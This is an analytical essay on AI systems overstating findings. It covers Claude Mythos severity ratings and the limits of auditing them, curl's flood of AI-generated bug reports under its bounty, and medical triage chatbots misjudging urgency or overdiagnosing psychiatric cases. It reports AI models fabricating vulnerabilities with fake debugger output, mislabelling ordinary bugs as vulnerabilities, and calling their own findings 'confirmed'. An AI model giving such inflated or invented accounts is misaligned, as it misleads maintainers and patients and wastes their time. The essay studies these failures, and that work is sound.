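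The main reason is probably that the table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report to maintainers, and Anthropic gives priority to high and critical ones. A finding that a reviewer lowers to medium is less likely to qualify, so the table tends to leave out such disagreements. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and the table covers fewer than a third of that number. If the 198 reports in April were selected in a similar way, their 89% is too favourable for the same reason.

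Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they account for project-specific rules that Claude cannot see. A model that rates a flaw too high because it lacks those rules has made an error, but it has not exaggerated if it says the rating is provisional. If it calls the flaw "critical" without that qualification, it claims more than it could know.

### Why an audit of severe ratings cannot show a lean

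Suppose a rater grades 100 severe findings and 100 minor ones. It rates 20 of the minor findings severe and 20 of the severe ones minor, so its errors cancel out. An auditor who checks only the 100 findings rated severe will find 80 correct ratings, 20 that are too high and none that are too low, because the 20 severe findings rated minor are not in the sample.

At the time of the May audit, Mythos had rated 16,817 findings medium or low. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by then, across all severity levels. If that figure includes nearly all of the 1,752 severe ratings that were audited, reviewers had checked about 28% of all severe ratings and about 1% of the medium and low ones.

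If the downgrade rate in the May figures held across all 6,202 severe ratings, about 1,745 real flaws would fall below high. Underrated flaws would offset these if 1,745 of the 16,817 medium and low ratings, or about 10%, should have been high or critical. In the November table, the firms raised 38 of 438 medium and low ratings to high or critical. That 8.7% is close to the 10% needed, but the 438 were not a random sample. Reviewers may have started with the findings that looked most serious, and an upgrade makes a finding more likely to appear in the table. The 31% downgrade rate is therefore compatible with either a strong lean toward exaggeration or almost none.

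The November table appears to show Claude overrating severity. The firms lowered 169 ratings and raised 56. Most of the reductions were from critical to high, and Claude rated 302 findings critical while the firms rated 189 critical. The totals for high and critical combined were close, at 1,430 for Claude and 1,411 for the firms. Counting each grade as one step, Claude's ratings averaged 0.08 steps higher than the firms'.

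This small lean could reverse with a different mix of findings. Claude had rated 77% of the findings in the table high or critical, compared with 27% of everything Mythos had found by May. If the table had the May mix and reviewers changed ratings within each group at the same rates, they would lower 3.5% of ratings and raise 7.3%, so Claude would appear to understate severity. The medium and low findings in the table are probably unrepresentative, so this is not good evidence that Claude underrates flaws. But it does mean that the published agreement figures cannot show whether Claude overrates or underrates them.

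In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the 89% figure "impressive, but incomplete" because they did not know how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. The May audit provided a partial answer for severe ratings, but none for the rest.

A conclusive audit would draw findings at random from the model's complete output, including those it rated low and those it called ordinary bugs, before anyone decided which to report. It could sample severe findings at a higher rate if the analysis weighted each group by its true size. A random sample of 400 from the 16,817 medium and low ratings would measure an upgrade rate near 10% to within about three percentage points. Reviewers should not see the model's rating, since it could influence their own. At least two should rate each finding independently, because 88% agreement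 between a model and an expert is hard to interpret without a measure of how often two experts agree. The published result would have to include every verdict, even those on findings that nobody reported.

### Two scans of curl

The two scans of curl come closer to such an audit in that curl's maintainers received both the findings that the AI systems labeled as vulnerabilities and those labeled as ordinary bugs.

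| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

The Mythos scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session rechecked each candidate finding against the source before recording it. "Confirmed" in the report meant that the model had confirmed its own findings, which Stenberg found a little amusing. The model was restrained in other respects, reporting no memory-safety vulnerabilities and noting that curl's most heavily used code was unlikely to contain flaws. Stenberg wrote his account while the team was still investigating the findings the model had called ordinary bugs, and he mentions none that proved to be a vulnerability. All four known classification errors therefore overstated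 the problem, but four is a small sample.

OSS Scanner claimed to have found 45 vulnerabilities. Forty-one were real defects, but only five were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, so the tool mislabeled 36 of the 41, or about seven in eight. Nearly all of the 45 had the lowest severity grade, so the tool exaggerated the kind of problem far more than its severity. It had a separate category for ordinary bugs, so it didn't have to call every defect a vulnerability.

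The tool was right 91% of the time if every real defect counts, but only 11% of the time if the maintainers must accept the defect as a vulnerability. The higher figure is very close to the 90.6% of severe findings that reviewers accepted as valid in Anthropic's May audit. A company could truthfully publish that figure while maintainers rejected most of the reports they received.

Stenberg cautions that curl had raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have qualified under the earlier standard, so part of the low confirmation rate may reflect the stricter standard rather than errors by the tool. Curl is also an unusually hard target. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years had been low or medium in severity, and that the most recent high-severity one dated from October 2023. Serious flaws still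 turn up occasionally, and the project brought forward its October release because of one "rather significant flaw" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). But when serious flaws are rare, a larger share of any scanner's findings will lie near the line between bug and vulnerability, where mistakes are most likely.

Human reporters also report ordinary bugs as security vulnerabilities. About 43% of the security reports that curl received in the usual way in 2026 were "just a bug", compared with 80% of the OSS Scanner findings. This suggests that the scanner misclassified bugs more often than the typical reporter did. However, many of those reporters used AI, so the 43% is not a rate for unaided people, and curl's yearly confirmation rates also shifted as the mix of reporters changed.

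Other comparisons with people are weaker. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers. That rate measures how many of the reported bugs were real and doesn't show whether their severity ratings were right. Al Haddad and colleagues note that CVSS often gives high severity scores to vulnerabilities that attackers are unlikely to exploit, and that only 2% to 7% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited. Exaggerated urgency was therefore already a problem before language models began rating flaws, and the models may have learned some of it from existing records.

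### The same code with a different grade

Some errors in severity are random. The security company Tenable had eleven experts test Mythos for a month. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same code and prompt. Tenable has a commercial reason to emphasise this variation, because it sells conventional scanning products and contrasts the variation with tools that give identical results every time.

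A constant tendency to exaggerate would raise the ratings in every run, so it cannot explain why ratings differ between runs. Repeated runs can separate this bias from random error. If a model rates each finding nine times, averaging the ratings reduces the random error to about a third but leaves any bias unchanged. An observer can then compare the average with an independent expert's rating to estimate any bias.

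Random variation can still produce exaggerated reports, depending on how people combine the results of repeated runs. Suppose a model overrates a medium-severity flaw in 20% of runs and rates it correctly in the rest. A team that scans the code five times and keeps the highest grade will overrate the flaw 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with about 6% if it uses the median grade.

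## How bug bounties turned weak findings into a surge of reports

A doubtful finding burdens nobody until someone sends it to a project that has promised to read every report. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws, give people a reason to send it. Curl paid bounties for almost seven years and then stopped, so its record covers periods with and without them.

### From prompt to payment

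In May 2025, curl received a report of a "novel exploit" in its code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol used to transfer web pages. The report came through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies and open-source projects, and included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which Stenberg described the case and admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

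A sender can write such a report in minutes by asking a chat model for a flaw in curl, telling it to make the flaw sound horrible and pasting the answer into a form. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report then occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, and his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl. If a report lacks a reproducer (a script that triggers the flaw), the team has to write one because it needs a test for the fix (Stenberg, 2026, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*).

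Follow-up questions take more time. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, Stenberg describes reporters who did not understand what he was asking, passed the question to their model and pasted back its overlong answer. A weak report that gets through also takes up time outside the project. Curl has an estimated thirty billion installations, and security teams around the world run checks and updates whenever it publishes an entry in the CVE catalogue.

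The reporting threshold, C / (C + G), is the lowest confidence at which a report is worth sending. Suppose the sender values time at $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on a report, so that each report costs $5. If the reward is R dollars, a failed report loses $5 and a successful one gains R − 5, so the threshold is 5 / R. Curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 it had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 valid reports, an average of about $1,100. Under its 2025 rules, Google's open-source programme offered between $101 and $7,500 for flaws in its software products. The last column of the table assumes twenty hours of research by hand, at a cost of $600.

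| Reward | Threshold, ten minutes' work | Threshold, twenty hours' work |
|---|---|---|
| $101 (Google, lowest) | 5% | never worth sending |
| $500 (curl, low severity) | 1% | never worth sending |
| $1,100 (curl, average) | 0.45% | 55% |
| $7,500 (Google, highest for products) | 0.07% | 8% |
| $10,000 (curl, critical) | 0.05% | 6% |

At curl's average reward of about $1,100, a finding that takes ten minutes' work, valued at $5, breaks even if it has a 1 in 220 chance of being real. One that takes twenty hours needs better than even odds. In 2025, when fewer than one report in twenty was valid, a sender with a 5% success rate would still have made about $50 per report (0.05 × $1,100 − $5). People who forwarded AI output unread probably had a lower success rate, since the overall rate includes skilled researchers, but they would still have broken even at 0.5%.

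At the same $30 an hour, the team's time to read a report costs between $45 and $360. If a valid report is worth $1,100 to the project, sending one makes sense for the two sides combined only if its chance of being valid exceeds 4.5% at the lower cost or 33% at the higher. Fixing a flaw in such widely used software may be worth far more than $1,100, which would lower both thresholds. The sender's private threshold would still be at least ten times too low, because the sender pays only $5 of a total cost of at least $50.

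Smaller rewards would not do much to close that gap. In Computer Weekly's article, Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, recommends lower bounties, but Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bounties at Microsoft, says any payment can be enough incentive for cheap AI labour. The formula supports Moussouris's view, because halving a $500 reward only raises the threshold from 1% to 2%. Penalties did not raise it much either. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but a newcomer can open another account.

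The reward scale also encouraged inflated severity grades. Stenberg said in his talk that the $10,000 prize was a "pipe dream" and "that's why every report is labeled critical". Curl's team sets the final grade, so a false label could not earn the prize by itself, but reporters risked nothing by adding one, and it might attract attention. Under Google's rules, reporters at least lost nothing by grading a flaw cautiously, because the panel judged each flaw by the most dangerous attack it could think of and raised the reward if the reporter had missed something.

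All of this assumes that senders know the odds that their findings are real. Stenberg thought that many reporters sincerely believed they were helping, because the marketing of AI products had misled them. Someone who thinks a finding has a 90% chance of being real needs a reward of only $6 to justify $5 of effort, and public credit for discovering a flaw could easily be worth that much. Ending the payments should therefore deter people who send findings they know are unlikely to be real in the hope of getting money, but not people who trust the model too much. Reports from the second group will improve only if the models improve or the senders learn to check the findings.

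### Curl's record

Curl's bounty began in April 2019, as Stenberg recalls in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). For years the team confirmed more than 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the number of reports doubled and the confirmation rate fell below 5%.

Recognisable AI text explains little of that fall. In July 2025, Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as "AI slop" and about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. Without the slop, the confirmation rate would have been about 6% (5 / 80), still far below the earlier level. The remaining 75% were neither genuine nor obviously machine-written, although he suspected AI had produced many of them. He has also suggested that researchers may have found the easiest flaws during the bounty's first five years.

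In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, none of which described a vulnerability. The project announced that it would stop paying for reports at the end of the month. It wrote in its new policy that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). Curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. It returned to HackerOne after a month, on 1 March, partly because GitHub offered no way to publish rejected reports, but it did not bring back the payments (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

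By April, slop was no longer a problem, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. He put the confirmation rate at 15% to 16%, slightly above its 2024 level. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The table combines his approximate figures, with the number of reports in 2024 set to 100.

| Period | Reports | Confirmation rate | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, paid | 100 | about 15% | 15 | 85 |
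| 2025, paid | 200 | under 5% | under 10 | over 190 |
| Spring 2026, unpaid | 400 | 15–16% | about 62 | about 338 |

Curl was rejecting roughly three quarters more reports in spring 2026 than in 2025, and about four times as many as in 2024. Its confirmation rate still recovered because confirmed vulnerabilities rose even faster, to at least six times their 2025 level.

Each confirmed vulnerability also creates extra work, and the accurate reports put more pressure on the team than the fake ones had. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in May that he spent almost all his days on security reports, which by then averaged more than one a day, and that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

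In November, Stenberg wrote that slop reports, meaning those with made-up or misleading content, had been "practically gone" since spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Invented findings are a broader category because they also include complaints about documented behaviour. About 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near 15%, about four in ten reports described neither a bug nor a vulnerability. Some of these would have been duplicates, and others complaints about documented behaviour. Fabricated functions and debugger sessions have largely disappeared, but other invented findings may remain.

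Researchers kept overstating problems after the payments ended. In October 2026, when curl began handling minor reports in public, some people worried that a researcher might expose a serious flaw by mistaking it for a minor one. Stenberg considered the risk low because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. He and his colleagues have handled well over a thousand reports, so his remark is some evidence that researchers tend to exaggerate.

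The apparent lean toward overstated severity is weaker than it sounds. The team could quickly assess over 90% of submissions in recent years as less than high in severity, and a reporter can hardly understate a flaw that belongs at the lowest grade. People who underestimate a flaw are also likely to file it as an ordinary bug, so it never enters the security inbox. Measuring the lean properly would require checking how many ordinary bug reports later turned out to describe vulnerabilities.

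### Google, the Linux kernel and the Internet Bug Bounty

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about its supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

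*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that Google had already demanded stronger proof in March because many AI-generated reports contained hallucinations about how to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. The reports sent to curl were improving that month, but GitHub still had trouble in May, when one of its security engineers complained about reports that lacked a proof of concept and reports of attacks that worked only in theory.

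The Linux kernel project complained mainly about duplicate reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* recounts that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. In a longer quotation in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, he says people on the list were spending all their time forwarding reports and replying that someone had already fixed the flaw weeks earlier. Duplicates can be entirely accurate, so a large number of them is not evidence of exaggeration, but someone still has to read each one.

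Bounties make duplication worse because they usually pay only the first reporter. If n people send the same valid finding and each is equally likely to be first, each has a 1/n chance of the reward. With a $500 reward and a $5 cost per report, sending one remains worthwhile until a hundred people do it, so one real flaw could attract 99 useless reports. Agreement among duplicate reports is also weaker evidence than usual, because five people using the same model may all repeat its mistake. A maintainer who treats their reports as independent will overestimate the chance that the flaw is real.

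HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March 2026 for a different reason. It said that "AI-assisted research is expanding vulnerability discovery across the ecosystem" and that the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them had shifted. It didn't blame invalid reports. The programme pooled money from software companies to reward flaws found in open-source projects, and had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to the InfoWorld figures in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It devoted 80% of its rewards to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them.

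Curl's figures suggest how quickly valid reports could have drained such a fund. By late November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, the same number that the bounty had paid for between 2019 and July 2025. At the old average, they would have cost another $90,000. Stenberg's message *A future off HackerOne?* (2025) indicates that curl's bounty had been part of the Internet Bug Bounty, so the project would probably have lost its funding in March even if it had wanted to keep paying. The JavaScript platform Node.js did lose its funding, and announced the end of its rewards in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

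### Did ending the payments end the invented reports?

Several other things changed at curl in the same few months that it stopped paying bounties, so the end of payments may not be the only reason the invented reports stopped. The simplest explanation is still that money attracted them. Google's experience fits this explanation too, since it kept paying and received mostly invalid submissions.

The timing fits only loosely. Curl stopped paying on 31 January. In his 12 February mailing-list update, *Daniel's week* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent but that AI slop had already appeared in the new, unpaid inbox. In his 27 February update, he put the total for the GitHub month at eight reports, one of them confirmed. That sample is too small to show whether quality had improved, because at the old rate of 5%, eight reports would include at least one real vulnerability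 about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%).

When curl returned to HackerOne, it still paid no reward, but new reports came in at once and soon exceeded the 2025 rate. February was therefore probably quiet more because of the unfamiliar inbox than because of the missing reward. Even without money, HackerOne offers reporters an established account and a public reputation.

Ease of submission may also affect where reporters send their findings. Curl closed its inbox for all of July 2026, after receiving more than one report a day in the spring. If reporters had saved their findings for August, at least thirty should have been waiting. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026 counted seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that other security teams he belonged to saw no comparable slowdown over the summer. Some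 reporters may have turned to projects that were still accepting reports.

Meanwhile, language models were improving. In April, almost every report still involved AI, but most were now very high quality. In an informal poll, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Those projects had not all ended a bounty when curl did, on 31 January, so a change in the tools explains the shared trend better than curl's decision does. Chance may also have contributed, because curl announced the end of its bounty during an exceptionally bad month, so some improvement was likely anyway.

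The mix of people sending reports has also changed. Aisle, a company that combines AI tools with human experts, accounts for 35 of the curl vulnerabilities published over roughly the past year. A few productive teams like this can raise the confirmation rate even if the other reports don't improve.

The evidence on the effect of payment is mixed. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said their project had seen a 600% increase in such reports without ever offering a bounty, so money is not necessary for a surge. Payment also does not always ruin a programme. According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, a secondary source for the company's own figures, HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable. That share is higher than curl's without payment. But many HackerOne customers have paid staff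 who screen reports, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that bounties still work. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google cut some rewards for single reports on Android and Chrome but expected its total payments for 2026 to rise.

Google's open-source programme may also resemble curl's more than the descriptions of the two suggest. Curl's team did not confirm about 84% of its reports in spring 2026, and a company could fairly call the vast majority of those submissions invalid. Stenberg calls the quality of the same submissions high because many of the rejected reports describe real bugs. Google has not published how many of its invalid submissions were invented, how many were minor and how many fell outside the programme's rules.

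Ending the payments at curl did not stop the surge, and people still report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities with no prospect of a reward. Money may have sustained many of the invented reports in 2025, but curl's record cannot show how many. The timing and the trend at other projects suggest that better models are the larger cause of the improvement since March, though I would not put a number on their effect.

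Node.js could provide a cleaner test. It lost its rewards because an outside fund paused, not because its maintainers could no longer cope with the reports they received, so a natural drop after an unusually bad month is less likely to distort the comparison. Comparing its monthly counts of invented, misclassified and duplicate reports with those of similar projects that still pay would come much closer to isolating the effect of money.

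### The model and the person who forwards its output

An invented report reaches a maintainer only if a model produces it and a person fails to stop it. Suppose 80% of a model's findings are false. If someone forwards them all unread, 80% of the reports are false. If that person instead tests each finding and discards 95% of the false ones and none of the real ones, 17% of the reports are false (4 false for every 20 real). A model with only 20% false findings would give nearly the same result with nobody checking. A maintainer who sees only the finished reports therefore cannot tell whether most are real because the model is good or because someone checked its findings.

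While curl was receiving many reports of invented flaws, Stenberg and others were using AI tools to find more than 100 real bugs that earlier methods had missed. He stressed that a clever human had to decide which discoveries were valid and important. Joshua Rogers, who had made his name finding bugs with AI, supported the decision to end curl's payments, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. The models of 2025 could evidently contribute to good reports, so much of the difference in quality came from which tools people chose and whether they checked the results.

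The improvement since spring 2026 seems to come from the models. Stenberg still complains of reporters who leave all their communication to AI, so not all reporters have become more careful. But creating a working reproducer, once a difficult part of a reporter's job, now takes "just a prompt or two". A model that has to trigger a flaw in a running program will discard many false findings before anyone sends them.

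Reproducing a bug with a script is not enough to show whether it is a vulnerability. Many recent reports combine curl's options in sequences that no real application would use. The scripts trigger real unexpected behaviour, but it is unlikely to harm any user. OSS Scanner mislabelled most of its curl findings with no bounty hunter involved, so this kind of exaggeration can happen without a person seeking payment. Stenberg thinks both models and human reporters are poor at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs.

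People sometimes persist in trying to have a minor bug recognised as a vulnerability. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in the way it checked a website's certificate. An attack would have required an address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow, and probably an attacker already on the victim's machine. The team decided that the risk was too small for a CVE entry. Although only the bug's classification was still in dispute, the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the CVE catalogue, which contacted curl in February, May and June 2026. On 24 June, six months after the fix, MITRE ruled that the bug was not a vulnerability. Stenberg declined to speculate about why the entry mattered so much to the reporter, and he doesn't mention whether AI was involved.

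## Overstated diagnoses and medical urgency

Medical advice can overstate a problem in much the same ways as a bug report. Diagnosing a psychiatric disorder in someone who has none is an invented finding, and recommending care that is too urgent for a real illness is severity inflation. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with NHS 111, the British health service's online symptom checker. Both chatbots recommended more urgent care for a kidney infection than the reference standard called for. Gemini's answer mentioned that the infection could progress to kidney damage or sepsis.

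Overdiagnosis is a correct finding of something that would never have caused harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the term to slow-growing cancers that would never lead to symptoms or death. Suppose a scan finds a small breast tumour in a 73-year-old woman who will die of heart disease ten years later and would never have noticed the tumour without the scan. A pathologist confirms the cancer, and no impartial expert would call the report exaggerated, but the surgery does her no good. The nearest counterpart in software is a genuine vulnerability that no attacker would have used. Psychiatrists also use the term for disorders wrongly attributed to patients, but those findings are false.

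### Emergencies rated too low, minor complaints too high

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers consumers' health questions and suggests how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days of the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. They ran each version in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 replies. Three physicians independently chose the right level of urgency from clinical guidelines and agreed closely. For half of the case descriptions, they accepted only one level as correct:

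| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 83, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 9 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 37 |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 33, all not urgent enough |

Errors at the lowest level of urgency can only be too alarming, and errors at the highest can only be too reassuring, so a system that tends to choose the middle levels would produce this pattern without any preference for alarm or reassurance. Ramaswamy and colleagues favour that explanation. Even if every error at the two middle levels was too reassuring, the alarming errors would outnumber the reassuring ones by 83 to 79. But the test included twice as many home-care replies as emergency replies, and with equal numbers either kind of error could be more common.

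The two kinds of error differed more in their consequences. Most of the overly urgent advice was to schedule a doctor's visit, and no patient who needed only home care was told to go to an emergency department. In the 33 underrated emergencies, the advice was to seek evaluation within a day or two.

The finding that ChatGPT Health underrated about half of all emergencies rests on only two scenarios, an asthma attack, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test with 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it never underrated the emergency. Across both sets, it underrated 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. It struggled with emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing. In the asthma case, its explanations cited a slightly raised carbon dioxide level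 as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The two chatbots that overrated the kidney infection made the opposite mistake and gave too much weight to what might happen later.

The service was much less likely to overstate the urgency of minor complaints when it had test results. It rated 95% of the home-care cases too urgent when it had only symptoms, and 34% when it also had examination and laboratory findings. For a viral sore throat, 13 of 16 replies recommended seeing a doctor when the description gave only symptoms, but none did when it included a negative strep test. Most people who consult a chatbot have no such results, so the service probably overstates the urgency of minor complaints more often in ordinary use than it did in the overall results.

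The same kind of information can also give false reassurance. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the description included laboratory values. In another scenario, a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies to the version that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 replies to the version that also included normal blood tests, although normal blood tests do not make suicide less likely.

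Studies of other tools also find that some urgency ratings are too low and others too high. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports rates of 2% to 17% for advice that was not urgent enough and 8% to 29% for advice that was too urgent. In a study by Verzantvoort and others, 14 of 126 assessments were too low and 10 were too high. In a larger set of 877 assessments, 17% were too low and 29% too high. None of the studies in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage.

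The choice of test cases can determine whether a symptom checker seems to overstate or understate urgency. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used past cases in which triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, had been linked to harm. Of 390 trials, 25 produced advice that was not urgent enough and 9 produced advice that was too urgent. Cases linked to harm are likely to be serious, which leaves more room to underrate their urgency than to overrate it. All 25 of the low ratings came from four case descriptions, so they reflect a few specific gaps in the tool rather than a general tendency to understate urgency.

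Written cases are an imperfect guide to real use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared people who consulted a chatbot with language models playing the part of patients. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, more often than the real participants did, and their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted the real participants' scores.

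### When sending a healthy person to hospital is right

Consider 100 people with asthma symptoms, each of whom has a 15% chance of being in an emergency. Suppose a needless hospital visit costs $1,000 in fees and lost time, and a missed emergency costs $10,000 in harm and extra treatment. Sending all 100 to hospital leads to 85 needless visits and costs $85,000. Telling them all to stay at home misses 15 emergencies and costs $150,000. Sending them all is the better policy, even though 85% of them will not have needed to go.

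The threshold has the same form as the one for bug reports. It is the cost of a needless visit divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed emergency, which is $1,000 / $11,000, or about 9%. If a missed emergency costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold falls to about 1%.

As with bug reports, whether such advice exaggerates depends on its wording. A chatbot could tell each of these people that their symptoms are probably not dangerous, but that a 15% risk is high enough to justify going to hospital tonight. Telling them they are having a life-threatening attack would exaggerate the danger, even though the recommended action is the same.

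Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used this reasoning to reanalyse the ChatGPT Health cases. They asked several models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the two answers over many cases reveals the probability threshold implied by a model's recommendations. The models ranked cases well, giving the emergency the higher probability in 95% to 99% of pairs made up of one emergency and one non-emergency.

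ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of non-emergencies to hospital. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and needlessly sent 12% to 28% of non-emergencies. These rates are rough because they rest on the same two emergency scenarios. Which behaviour is better depends on how many users have an emergency. The next table applies the costs above to 1,000 users, comparing ChatGPT Health with a hypothetical cautious tool that has the worst figures in the other models' range, catching 94% of emergencies and sending 28% of the other users to hospital.

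| Users with an emergency | Tool | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ChatGPT Health's rates | 26 | 95 | $355,000 |
| 5% | Cautious tool | 3 | 266 | $296,000 |
| 1% | ChatGPT Health's rates | 5.2 | 99 | $151,000 |
| 1% | Cautious tool | 0.6 | 277 | $283,000 |

The two tools break even when about 3.8% of users have an emergency, or about 0.4% if each missed emergency costs $100,000. A chatbot that mostly answers questions about colds and rashes may therefore need a different threshold from one a hospital uses to sort people arriving with chest pain.

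Yamin and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on, in the prompt that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral. The model then caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals. Other capable models also shifted in the requested direction, though the Claude models shifted less than requested. Much of ChatGPT Health's poor result therefore seems to come from its threshold for recommending emergency care and not from a lack of medical knowledge. The threshold cannot explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals.

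When not told how serious each kind of error was, the 18 model configurations in the study treated missed emergencies as moderately to strongly worse than needless referrals. ChatGPT Health behaved as if needless referrals were worse. OpenAI has not disclosed the service's instructions, and the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, so outsiders cannot check whether those instructions caused the difference.

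### Too many diagnoses from one description

Models' tendency to overdiagnose is clearer in psychiatric case descriptions. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 106 teaching cases from a companion book to the DSM-5-TR, the standard American manual of mental disorders. The book lists 163 diagnoses across these cases. Each model listed its own diagnoses for each case. In a second procedure, it also compared its diagnoses in pairs and dropped one if the other explained the symptoms better.

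| Model | Extra diagnoses | Missed diagnoses | Extra, after second procedure | Missed, after second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 | 39 | 79 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 38 | 72 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 36 | 67 | 42 |
| o3-pro | 48 | 28 | 40 | 37 |

Extra diagnoses outnumbered missed ones in every run, initially by 94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 20 for o3-pro. The second procedure could only remove diagnoses, so its value depended on how strongly the model tended to overdiagnose. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it removed 54 wrong diagnoses and three correct ones. For o3-pro, it removed eight wrong diagnoses and nine correct ones, which reduced the excess from 20 to three without making the list more accurate overall.

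One of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, but all four models, which date from the first half of 2025, gave at least one. The prompt was partly responsible, because it introduced each case as a patient with "one or more" diagnoses. Similarly, asking GPT-4o to repair code that was already correct made it reject more sound programs. A single case also cannot show how often models would invent a disorder in a healthy person. That rate matters more outside the classroom, where far fewer people have a disorder than in a teaching book. Sarma and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people diagnosing themselves online.

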